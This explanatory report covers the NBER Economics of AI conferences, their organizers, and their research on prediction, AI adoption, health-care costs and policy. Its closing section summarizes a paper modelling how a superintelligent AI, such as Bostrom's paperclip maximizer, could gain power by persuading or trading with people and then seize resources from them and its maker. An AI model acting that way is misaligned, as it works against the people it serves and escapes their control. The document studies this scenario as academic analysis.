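# The organizers of the NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences and their views on AI

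## Who runs the NBER conferences on the economics of AI, and what have they produced?

The NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences are yearly meetings where economists present research on how AI affects productivity, jobs, competition, science and politics. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, has run them since 2017, usually in Toronto. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto founded the series, and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became an organizer in 2018. In September 2025, Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson ran a separate NBER workshop at Stanford University on "transformative" AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the whole economy. These meetings have produced four books. The six organizers have also written extensively about AI outside the meetings,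 and their expectations for it differ.

### The NBER and its rules

The NBER was founded in 1920 and describes itself as private, non-profit and non-partisan, for instance on its page for *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). Most of its affiliated researchers are also university professors. The bureau circulates their working papers, organizes conferences and turns some of the conferences into books.

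People attend the AI conferences by invitation, but anyone may submit a paper. In its 2026 call for papers, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the NBER welcomed work by early-career scholars and by researchers without an affiliation, and promised to invite every co-author of any paper the organizers chose. The sessions follow a fixed format. At the 2023 conference, according to the NBER, authors had 20 minutes to present, a discussant (an economist whom the organizers ask to criticize the paper) had 10, and the audience then had 15 for questions.

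The NBER forbids policy recommendations in the conference books. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019) reprints the directors' resolution, which requires the bureau to present economic facts and their interpretation "in a scientific manner without policy recommendations". The president runs an internal review of each manuscript and then notifies every director. Publication must wait forty-five days, during which any director may request a copy and object that it recommends a policy. If the author or editor disputes the objection, the president appoints a committee of the board to decide, which adds thirty days. The resolution exempts conference comments by people who are not NBER affiliates. Working papers do not go through the directors' review, but they too must avoid policy recommendations.

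The organizers' opinions on what governments should do appear mostly outside the NBER volumes, because contributors to those volumes may analyze policies such as taxes but not recommend them. One example is an essay collection from Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford, which has the same title as an NBER book, "The Economics of Transformative AI". According to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, Korinek and his co-author Lee Lockwood argue in the collection that governments should preserve their fiscal capacity to deal with displaced workers.

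### The six organizers

The three founders hold chairs at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. The NBER lists Agrawal as Geoffrey Taber Chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation, Gans as Jeffrey S. Skoll Chair of Technological Innovation and Entrepreneurship, and Goldfarb as Rotman Chair in AI and Healthcare. Gans works on innovation and business strategy, while Goldfarb has also studied online marketing and privacy. Agrawal founded and directs the Creative Destruction Lab, a university program that helps early-stage companies. Tucker, at MIT, helped lead the NBER's group on the economics of digitization before it merged with the AI group.

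Korinek is a professor in the economics department and the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia, and faculty director of the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford, a senior fellow of its Institute for Human-Centered AI and director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Both descriptions come from the bookseller Schweitzer Online's notes on the editors of the 2026 volume.

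At least two of the six have financial ties to the business they study. In a March 2026 statement on the NBER's website, Agrawal reports pay from the Creative Destruction Lab, shares in a number of technology companies, and board seats at two firms, Genpact and Sanctuary. Brynjolfsson reports that industry partly funds his laboratory and that he has given more than 400 talks, some for a fee. Agrawal stands to gain if technology companies do well, but these ties do not refute either man's arguments.

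### Toronto, September 2017

Economists had written little about AI when the founders organized the first conference, and that work relied on data about older machines such as factory robots. In their *Introduction* to the 2019 volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb quote their invitation to the conference. They asked recipients to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to change whole industries, and to imagine that the leading economists had met then to plan their research. They proposed to do this for AI with "30 leading economists" and a 20-year horizon.

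The meeting took place on September 13–14, 2017. The founders wanted questions more than results, so each guest wrote about a topic in their own specialty and was free to speculate. Three well-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Russ Salakhutdinov, came to explain what AI could do and what they expected of it. The NBER lists fourteen papers, on subjects including trade, consumer privacy, market design, income distribution and growth.

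Later participants have quoted most readily from the remarks of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics. He told the economists that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there". He said people judge badly largely because of noise, the random scatter in decisions that should be the same, and that a machine can be far more consistent. He expected robots to predict emotions better than people do, and thought there was little in human abilities that "computers will not eventually be programmed to do". Agrawal read from these remarks at Stanford eight years later, and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call them "remarkably prescient" in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Kahneman gave a reason to think that machines can in principle match people, but he set no date and left open most of the economic questions, such as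 what the machines would cost and who would use them.

The founders were more guarded in print. Their 2019 introduction separates three things that people call AI. Machine learning is a statistical tool for prediction, which means using information one has to fill in information one lacks. The founders based their own account of what AI does for firms on this idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive work. Automation is a process that may follow from AI but can also happen without it. Most chapters concern machine learning. The editors say that AGI was "not a focal aspect" of any chapter, though they thought its consequences were worth exploring whether it came soon, in a millennium or never.

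The discussions at the conference seem to have gone further than the papers. Patrick Francois, an economist at the University of British Columbia who wrote a comment for the volume, recalls that many of them were about what would happen if humans could do nothing better than machines. He found the scientists' views on this compelling.

The volume, with the subtitle "An Agenda", has four themes:

- **AI as a general purpose technology.** Economists use this term for a technology that spreads through many sectors and keeps improving, as steam power and computing did. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson asked why measured productivity was growing so slowly while AI advanced so fast, and put most of the blame on the time firms need to build what must go with it. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern found that machine learning had been moving quickly into other sciences since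 about 2009.
- **Growth, jobs and inequality.** Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks. Machines displace workers from some tasks, which lowers labor's share of income, and the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage pushes it back up. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth depends on whatever is essential and yet hard to improve, so that even AI able to improve itself might not make growth explode.
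- **Regulation.** Five chapters take up machine learning and the rules for markets.
- **Economics itself.** The last chapters ask how AI will change the way economists do research.

The organizers report that several chapters have become standard reading in many doctoral courses. Some outside support for their influence comes from an attendee from the British research foundation Nesta, who by 2019 was calling Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model the dominant framework for AI and labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo had built the model from earlier work, though, so the Toronto meeting can be credited more with spreading it than with producing it.

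### How the subjects changed

From 2018 the series became a more regular research conference. The NBER's summary of the 2018 meeting, copied on vLex as *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Tucker as an organizer for the first time. It also lists talks by Brynjolfsson on machine learning and occupations and by Korinek on artificially intelligent agents in the economy. So Brynjolfsson and Korinek had taken part in the Toronto series for years before they ran the Stanford workshop with Agrawal.

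The four organizers also set out to train newcomers. They held a workshop for young scholars on September 25, 2019 (NBER, 2019), and another on September 23, 2020 (NBER, *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence, Fall 2020*, 2020). The main 2020 conference followed on Zoom the next day (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence, Fall 2020*, 2020).

The NBER lists almost 120 participants for the 2019 conference, up from the 30 economists first invited. They included Hinton, Google's chief economist Hal Varian, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Goldfarb described some of the discussions on the blog Digitopoly. Timothy Bresnahan criticized the task model, and after the debate that followed, Goldfarb thought the model explained the demand for labor well but was of little use for understanding competition between whole systems of production. Clark and the legal scholar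 Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private companies to compete to regulate AI. Jillian Grennan had found that stock analysts' work got worse as AI spread through finance, because the best analysts were leaving for other jobs.

The visitor from Nesta admired much of this but had two complaints. Most speakers had treated AI as a shock from outside the economy, when economists could study how companies and universities make it from data, computing power and skilled labor. The large-scale economic models also left out errors, bias and workers who ignore AI's advice, all of which other papers at the conference had documented inside particular firms.

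Four years later, the program included research on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023) opened with a keynote by Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Charles Jones of Stanford then presented a paper on how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth, and Gans was the discussant. "GPTs are GPTs", half of whose authors worked at OpenAI, estimated which jobs language models could affect. The title is a pun, since GPT also stands for "general purpose technology". The remaining five papers covered older concerns such as automation, privacy, and feedback between people and the pricing algorithm of the property site Zillow.

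The 2024 meeting was about politics. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, gave the keynote. According to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), speakers discussed digital advertising, the regulation of algorithms and the use of AI in education for nation-building. Paul Scharre, a national security analyst, spoke on military power. A volume followed, titled "The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence". In their *Introduction*, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues count it as the third in the series, after the 2019 agenda and a book on health care from the 2022 conference.

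Some chapters of the political volume report findings. Maria Petrova and colleagues conclude that factory automation probably increased the activity of right-wing populist politicians in the places it affected. In a Canadian study, people on the far left and the far right were both more skeptical of AI than traditional conservatives, who supported it most. Much of the rest of the volume consists of questions for others to answer. The editors attribute this to the field's early stage and the scarcity of data. The founders said almost the same about the whole subject in 2017.

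### Money and leadership

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy, has paid for much of this work. It helped the NBER start a working group on digitization in 2010 and another on AI in 2017. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Agrawal's Creative Destruction Lab also helped fund the first conference and sponsored the second. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb were joint principal investigators on a 2018 Sloan grant. By 2023 the sponsors included Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software code. Microsoft sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the conference's subject.

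In 2023 a second Sloan grant changed who was in charge. The Sloan Foundation (2023) gave the NBER $974,520 to merge the digitization and AI groups, with Tucker as investigator and Tucker and Goldfarb as leaders. The foundation's reasons were that the two fields were coming to share the same people and problems, and that "we cannot continue funding both communities indefinitely". For the next three years the merged group was to focus on the nature of work, political economy, and competition and innovation. The grant was to support workshops for doctoral students, a spring meeting in San Francisco, a fall meeting in Toronto and a session at the NBER's Summer Institute.

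The three founders no longer lead all of the NBER's work on the economics of AI. Goldfarb and Tucker run its Digital Economics and Artificial Intelligence Initiative, whose digital side was founded by Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard. Agrawal and Gans still organize the annual Toronto conference with them. The NBER's *Conferences and Meetings, Spring 2026* lists Goldfarb and Tucker, alongside younger colleagues, as organizers of the group's February tutorial and February research meeting, but does not list Agrawal or Gans for either. Separately, Brynjolfsson and Karen Dynan of Harvard were to organize an NBER conference on AI and economic statistics at Stanford in May 2026, which the bureau announced in *AI and Economic Measurement*.

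### Stanford, September 2025

The workshop on transformative AI met at Stanford on September 18–19, 2025, with funding from Sloan and Microsoft. The NBER lists Agrawal, Korinek and Brynjolfsson as the organizers. The workshop had a new assignment but kept the Toronto format of paper, discussant and questions.

Brynjolfsson opened by telling the participants that economists needed to "radically increase our attention to AI". He asked them to "suspend disbelief", assume that a transformative AI exists, and work out what follows in their own field. He illustrated this with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center". The editors describe this as millions of systems, each at or above the level of the world's best minds in virtually all cognitive domains and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

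Because the authors assumed that such AI would arrive, their chapters describe what would happen if it did and are not evidence that it will. The editors acknowledge this when they defend the exercise as the study of a "non-zero probability scenario", although they open the same introduction by saying that the world may be on the verge of the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution. The assignment also deliberately repeats the habit, which the visitor from Nesta had criticized in 2019, of treating AI as something that arrives from outside the model. The assumption let the authors study extreme cases without first settling when, or whether, they will occur.

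The NBER gives September 4, 2026 as the volume's publication date. Its sixteen chapters fall into five parts.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | AI as a new supply of "genius"; research and development; economic measurement |
| Markets, competition and organization | 4 | The market power of AI providers; AI agents that buy and sell; the cost of doing business; the shape of firms |
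| Labor, distribution and human welfare | 4 | Which workers can adapt; wages in the long run; meaning without work; algorithms that help people choose |
| Information, knowledge and systemic risks | 3 | Central planning against markets; scientific method; the incentive to produce original information |
| Policy and the long term | 2 | Taxation when income from work shrinks; spending on AI safety |

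Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote the opening chapter, "Genius on Demand", and Brynjolfsson and Korinek each co-wrote another. The last part comes close to breaking the NBER's rule against policy recommendations. Its editors promise policy frameworks and no advice, but in the closing chapter Charles Jones calculates that the best level of spending to reduce AI's existential risks probably exceeds 1% of national income a year, with baseline estimates around 16%. These figures come from a model that starts from the value people place on their own lives, but a policymaker could reasonably read them as a recommendation.

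The three organizers also wrote a program for other economists, "A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI" (2025). They arrange it around nine "Grand Challenges":

1. economic growth
2. innovation
3. income distribution
4. decision-making power
5. geoeconomics, or how economic strength bears on relations between states
6. information flows
7. AI safety
8. human well-being
9. the dynamics of the transition

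Growth, innovation and distribution carry over from the 2019 agenda. That book's themes did not include AI safety or the question of who will hold decision-making power. It did touch on well-being, when Betsey Stevenson of the University of Michigan asked how people would find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots took their jobs. The organizers also argue that because AI advances quickly while institutions and policies change slowly, research that waits for data may come too late to be useful.

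### The tenth conference

The NBER seems not to have held an AI conference in Toronto in 2025. Its *Conferences and Meetings, Fall-Winter 2025* lists only one general meeting on the economics of AI, the Stanford workshop. The organizers counted the September 2024 conference as the eighth and the NBER called the September 2026 conference the tenth, which is consistent only if the Stanford workshop counts as the ninth. The workshop therefore belongs to the series in a loose sense, although Gans, Goldfarb and Tucker did not organize it.

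The tenth conference, on September 23–24, 2026, returned to Toronto, the four usual organizers and Sloan funding. The call for papers covered how China creates, uses and regulates AI, and how it compares with the rest of the world. Suggested topics included the spread of AI among firms, its effects on productivity and inequality, trade, privacy and national security. Economists can study these topics without suspending disbelief because companies and governments already use the AI involved.

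## How do Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain what AI does to firms, and what policy do they favor?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask of AI what economists can ask of any new technology, which is what it makes cheaper, and their answer is prediction. In "Prediction Machines" (2018), they worked out what firms should expect when prediction becomes cheap. In "Power and Prediction" (2022), they explained why most firms had gained so little from AI. On policy, they tend to favor letting AI spread and learning about its harms from use, though Gans's argument for this is weaker where nobody can undo the harm.

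### Cheap prediction

Before they wrote the first book, Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) published the argument in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*. They compared AI with semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap. People first used it where they had always needed arithmetic, such as in accounting, and then found uses that nobody had thought of as arithmetic. Photography, for example, moved from chemistry to digital files, so demand rose for digital camera parts and fell for film chemicals.

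They expected prediction to follow the same course. Work that already depends on forecasts, such as managing inventory, gets cheaper first. Then people recast other problems as prediction. For example, programmers could not write a rule for every situation a car might encounter on a city street, so they could instead train software on millions of miles of driving to predict what a human driver would do. Human skill at prediction loses value because the machine is a cheaper substitute. Anything people use with prediction gains value, including data, the ability to act, and judgment, which means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

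In a visit to the doctor, the test results are data, the diagnosis is a prediction, weighing the treatments against the patient's age and family life is judgment, and the treatment is the action. If diagnosis becomes cheap, doctors will diagnose more often and find more illnesses early, and someone will have to make more treatment decisions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that AI "does not spell doom for human jobs". One reader of the article objected that the programmers and bankers whom AI displaces would compete for the remaining work and push down wages. The objection is sound in that higher demand for judgment raises pay only if the supply of people offering it does not rise as fast.

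Peter (2019), in *Prediction Machines*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, thought the book had too little of this economics and complained that much of it simply described subjects outside the authors' expertise.

### What a forecast is worth

The choice of whether to carry an umbrella shows how prediction depends on judgment. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a person rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 4. Without a forecast, never carrying an umbrella means an average daily inconvenience of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Always carrying one means an inconvenience of 1, so that is the better habit.

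A forecast that is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, correctly announces rain on 27% of days and wrongly announces it on 7%. A person who follows it carries the umbrella on 34% of days, for an average loss of 0.34. Rain comes without warning on 3% of days, which adds 0.03 × 4 = 0.12. The total is 0.46, compared with 1 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0.54. A person who minds getting wet a little less has a different habit without the forecast and gets a different value from it.

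| Average daily cost | Getting wet costs 4 | Getting wet costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never carry | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Follow the forecast | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Value of the forecast | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The person would leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast if the loss from getting wet were less than about 1.26, and would always carry it if the loss were more than 22. In either case the forecast would be worth nothing, because it would never change what they do.

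In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, written for the first conference volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model this relationship formally. In standard decision theory, a person doesn't know the state of the world θ but knows the payoff u(x, θ) of each action x in each state, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. A prediction is a signal that gives the person a more precise idea of how likely each state is. They assume that people also have to spend time and effort discovering u, a process they call judgment. A bank will refuse a card payment it is sure is fraudulent, but if it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

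In the simplest version of the model, a safe action always has a payoff of S, while a risky action has a higher or lower payoff depending on the state. Before anyone has exercised judgment, the risky action has the same chance of the higher payoff in every state, so even a perfect forecast of the state gives no reason to change the choice. Prediction becomes useful only when somebody has used judgment to work out what the action is worth in particular states. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult.

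Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb limited the claim in a separate paper, where they showed that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers the return to others. They added that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve the decisions. Gans has since written a textbook on the framework, *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the supply of and demand for predictions, how market structure affects their price, and the trade-offs in antitrust and privacy policy.

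### Language models and agents

The Toronto organizers say the framework still fits language models, even though writing an essay or a computer program does not look much like forecasting. Gans told an interviewer for IESE's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that a language model takes the words of a prompt and predicts which words should come next. Agrawal called ChatGPT a "next-best-word predictor" in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), a Harvard Business Review article, the three gave a practical reason for keeping the term. They argued that managers who forget that these tools are prediction machines will make strategic mistakes, because the tools do not come with the judgment of when and how to use them.

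Two readers had already pointed out the weak point in 2016, when they replied to Agrawal and Goldfarb's article. The first noted that the driving software predicts what a person would do, so software might equally well predict what most people would think right on an ethical question and adopt that answer. The second concluded that predictions about the state of the world complement judgment, while predictions about human choices substitute for it.

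Language models fit the second reader's description better than the weather forecast does. Their training text is full of people weighing one thing against another, and a model can imitate that weighing as well as repeat the facts. Agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, make small decisions about what matters throughout. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledged in 2016 that people would recast some judgment as prediction. In their 2019 model, though, they assumed that only humans can judge, because they saw no way for an AI to work out what people value beyond simple experiments in closed settings.

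"Prediction" is still a fair description of how a language model produces text, but this no longer means that human judgment will gain value. Whether it does now depends on how much judgment people are willing to let a machine imitate, and they may limit that for reasons unrelated to the machine's ability. Another reader in 2016 imagined an AI that advises against an expensive treatment with a 10% survival rate. The family may later hear of somebody who survived and blame the company behind the AI, so the company has good reason to leave the decision to a doctor.

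### Why large gains come late

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in the preface to "Power and Prediction", which Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes, that they had been wrong to think their first book covered everything they needed to say about the economics of AI. Agrawal explained in The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI* that they had concentrated on the supply of AI and "underappreciated demand". The firms that adopted AI quickly were those that could do so without changing anything else.

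The second book therefore distinguishes three uses of AI, which Gans defined in his interview with IESE. A point solution improves an existing procedure, as when a bank gets better at detecting fraud. An application solution makes a new procedure possible without changing the rest of the organization. A system solution is worthwhile only if the firm also changes other procedures. Gans said in November 2023 that AI had not yet completely transformed any industry.

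Their main historical evidence is electricity. Edison demonstrated the light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only a small fraction of American factories and households had electric power. Factory owners at first treated electricity as a cheaper substitute for steam. The larger gain came when they realized that power no longer had to come from one central engine, and built large, flat factories on cheap land outside the cities. That took about four decades. "With AI, we are closer to 1880 than 1920," they wrote, in a passage that Diana (2023) reproduces in *Power And Prediction*.

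Old rules can make a good prediction less useful. In *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans illustrate this with an imagined AI that picks the best next lesson for each pupil. In a school that promotes children by age, a child who finishes the year's material early can't move up a grade, and a teacher trained for one grade can offer little help. The same AI would be far more useful in a school that changed tutors according to each pupil's needs.

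Using AI for one decision can also make it harder to coordinate with others. A restaurant that forecasts demand accurately wastes less food, but its orders change from week to week, and its suppliers have to cope with the uncertainty. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) gave the first formal analysis of this problem in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* and found that relying on AI makes decisions more variable. A firm may therefore reject an AI that improves one decision if other people cannot adjust their own decisions to match.

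AI can also change who makes decisions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) argue in *From prediction to transformation* that when a machine makes the predictions, the right to decide tends to move to whoever can supply the judgment. They work through a hospital case in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer had used data from 246,265 emergency visits to build an AI that predicted heart attacks better than doctors did. Doctors can send a patient home, order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterization, a definitive but invasive procedure that costs about $28,000. Agrawal and his co-authors assigned rough payoffs to doctors and hospital administrators to work out what each would prefer.

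| Predicted chance of a heart attack | Doctor prefers | Administrator prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send home | Send home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterization |
| 99% | Catheterization | Catheterization |

Doctors and administrators now agree because the typical tested patient has about a 15% chance of a heart attack. A better AI sorts patients into those who are almost certainly well and those with, say, a 50% chance of a heart attack. The two sides disagree about the second group. The administrator could stop offering stress tests. The doctors might resist and call in a regulator, and an administrator who foresees this may decide not to adopt the AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that their payoffs are only illustrative. At 50%, the doctor's preference is worth $3,450 and the administrator's less than $700, so modest changes in the assumptions could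 remove the conflict. The example shows that better prediction can create a dispute, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The same paper reports firmer evidence about an earlier technology, electronic medical records, from research by David Dranove and colleagues. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers cut their costs several years after adopting the records. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption.

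### Health care as a test

The organizers gave the second day of their September 2022 conference to health care, where AI had spread more slowly than in other industries. Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and Tucker edited the resulting book, "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges", which appeared in March 2024. It contains four invited chapters and comments by doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others.

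In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, a Harvard economist and three McKinsey consultants estimate that AI could save 5 to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2024). They thought this possible within five years, using existing technology and without harming quality or access. They estimated the savings from individual uses, such as scheduling operating rooms and processing insurance claims, and scaled them up to the country. They also warn that much of their evidence comes from their own experience with organizations and is less rigorous than economists usually expect. Hospitals and insurers were not adopting the tools well, so the figure is best read as what they might save if they did.

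Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) explain in their *Introduction* that the contributors to each chapter blame a different obstacle. Dranove and Craig Garthwaite point to incentives, because physicians largely decide whether to use a diagnostic AI, and the AI could move much of their work to cheaper staff. Sahni and his co-authors blame management and doubt that the way physicians are paid is the problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer blame a lack of access to data, since researchers usually need an appointment at a hospital before they can see its records. Ariel Stern emphasizes unclear regulation and the difficulty of approving software that changes often. In its comment, a team at Duke Health with experience of more than 15 AI tools agreed with Dranove and Garthwaite about incentives. The team wrote that most uses bring no financial return, especially where insurers pay a fee for each service.

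Hospitals have bought a lot of AI since then. A March survey found that 75% of US health systems use at least one AI platform, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*. Many of the tools write up appointments or choose billing codes. A review by the US Government Accountability Office cites a study in which AI note-taking cut clinicians' documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment.

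So far the tools appear to have increased spending. The Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded from a January 2026 workshop that providers' use of AI is "increasing billing intensity and medical spending", Fierce Healthcare reports. A data firm that works with Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers put the cost of AI-enabled coding at $2.3 billion over three years, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Insurers have an interest in this finding, and an expert on the hospitals' side replied that the records had simply become more accurate. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Fortune (2026) reports that one diagnosis rose from 4% to 12.3% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment for it, hardly increased. When auditors examined the hospital system with the steepest rise, fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

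These sums are small beside the savings that Sahni and his co-authors projected, and labor and supplies still add more to costs than AI does. But spending has risen instead of falling, which supports the claim in "Power and Prediction" that AI does little for a system that nobody has redesigned. The book's focus on adoption can hide the fact that slow adoption is only part of the problem. A billing tool is a point solution that can be very profitable for a hospital, because insurers pay more for complicated cases, while everyone else's costs go up.

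### Adoption and profits

Spending on AI has often brought little return outside health care as well. In slides titled *Power and Prediction*, Goldfarb (2022) noted that only 10% of firms reported benefits from their spending. Language models have since produced measurable gains on single tasks. Gans told IESE in 2023 that they had halved the time needed for some coding work and raised productivity in writing routine memos by 37%. But he said that few of the firms that had invested in AI reported any benefit, and that many had invested without thinking through what they were doing.

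The Toronto organizers expect the firms that can reorganize most easily to benefit first. They have cited the economist Timothy Bresnahan's argument that technology companies gained first because they already had the data and could easily change how they worked. Goldfarb told the Rotman Insights Hub that for most companies AI has so far been an expense, because they are "doing what they always did" slightly better. He expects the investment to pay off only when firms find a much larger use for AI.

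The comparison with electricity fits less well on speed of adoption. Three quarters of US health systems already use at least one AI platform, whereas few factories had electric power twenty years after Edison's light bulb. Profits may still lag for the reason Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give, but also because the tools make too many mistakes or because competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. Low reported returns are consistent with all three explanations. A better test would compare firms that reorganized around AI with similar firms that only bought the software.

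In a 2018 draft on policy, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that the history of earlier technologies would probably be a poor guide if artificial general intelligence were imminent, but they set that case aside as speculative.

### Policy

That draft became Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, their main statement on government policy. They divide policy into rules on privacy, trade and liability, which affect how fast AI spreads, and labor and antitrust policies, which affect what AI does to employment, inequality and competition once it has spread.

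Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb seek a balance on privacy but give more evidence about the harm done by strict rules. Consumers may refuse to deal with firms that could misuse their data if protection is too weak, but firms cannot use data to innovate if it is too strict. Goldfarb and Tucker had found that European limits on online tracking made banner advertising 65% less effective than in the United States. Tucker and Amalia Miller had found that privacy rules slowed the spread of electronic medical records, which save lives. Agrawal and his colleagues acknowledge that none of this research concerned AI, and they accept that a society that regards privacy as a basic right should be willing to give something up for it.

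Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb see a role for trade policy because countries may weaken their privacy rules to get ahead in AI. Trade agreements could prevent this by setting common standards, as some already do for labor and the environment. They think such a race matters only if the winning country keeps most of the profits, and they were unsure that it would, because researchers share methods openly and accuracy improves only with the square root of the amount of data. A firm therefore needs four times the data to become twice as accurate, which also limits how far the largest companies can pull ahead on data alone. They also cite the argument that fear of lawsuits deters innovation in the United States, but note that liability law exists to prevent injuries and compensate the people who suffer them.

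In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI research. Goldfarb responded with *Pause artificial intelligence research?*, published in the Canadian Journal of Economics in March 2024. He considers the possible gains in productivity alongside worries that AI will automate jobs and could threaten human existence. In slides on the same subject, Goldfarb (2024) offers an economic interpretation of the letter's questions, including whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

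Gans (2024) addresses delay more directly in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, where he considers whether governments should hold AI back until they understand what damage it may do. His answer depends on how regulators learn. Some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until firms use it. In such cases, regulators learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals the problems sooner.

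As Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains, the argument also requires that people be able to withdraw the AI or repair the damage afterwards. If they cannot, they may discover a harm only when it is too late to act. Gans's case for speed is therefore strong for something like a hiring tool, which an employer can switch off, and much weaker for a dangerous model that anyone can copy and keep.

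## What do the Toronto organizers say about AI that matches or surpasses human experts?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have written much less about AI that could do nearly all cognitive work than about AI that makes one part of it cheaper. Gans has written the most about the danger of such powerful AI. In 2017 he argued that a superintelligent AI might choose not to seize power, and in 2023 that well-meaning funders could not protect the world from dangerous AI made by profit-seeking firms. In 2025 all three modeled an economy with an unlimited supply of AI "geniuses", in which routine knowledge workers lose their work and the best human experts still handle the hardest questions. The 2017 argument and the 2025 model both rest on assumptions open to serious doubt.

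### Why a paperclip maker might not seize power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent, it might turn everything on Earth into paperclips and get rid of anyone in its way, even if it had no wish to harm people. Its makers would face what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to keep an AI more capable than they are from acting against their interests. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that people may be unable to solve this problem and asks whether the AI could. He called the argument "preliminary" when he introduced it on Digitopoly in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, and published a version in the journal AI & Society in 2026.

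Gans starts from an existing model, the "jungle" economy, in which power replaces trade and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. An AI that was stronger than every human, and could always use more resources, would end up with all of them. But a newly built paperclip AI has no strength and must spend resources to gain some. It can then take from the weakest people and use what it takes to become stronger still. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until nobody is stronger. Its first step can't require any resources, because it begins with none. Philosophers usually suppose that it would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

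In this economy, anyone who switches on an AI loses all their resources to it if three conditions hold:

1. The AI's interests differ from its maker's.
2. The AI wants more resources than the maker and everyone weaker than the maker own between them.
3. The AI is stronger than its maker.

These conditions don't require the maker to be human. Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that only an AI that specializes in gaining power can gain it. He defends both assumptions with the usual economic argument for specialization, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832.

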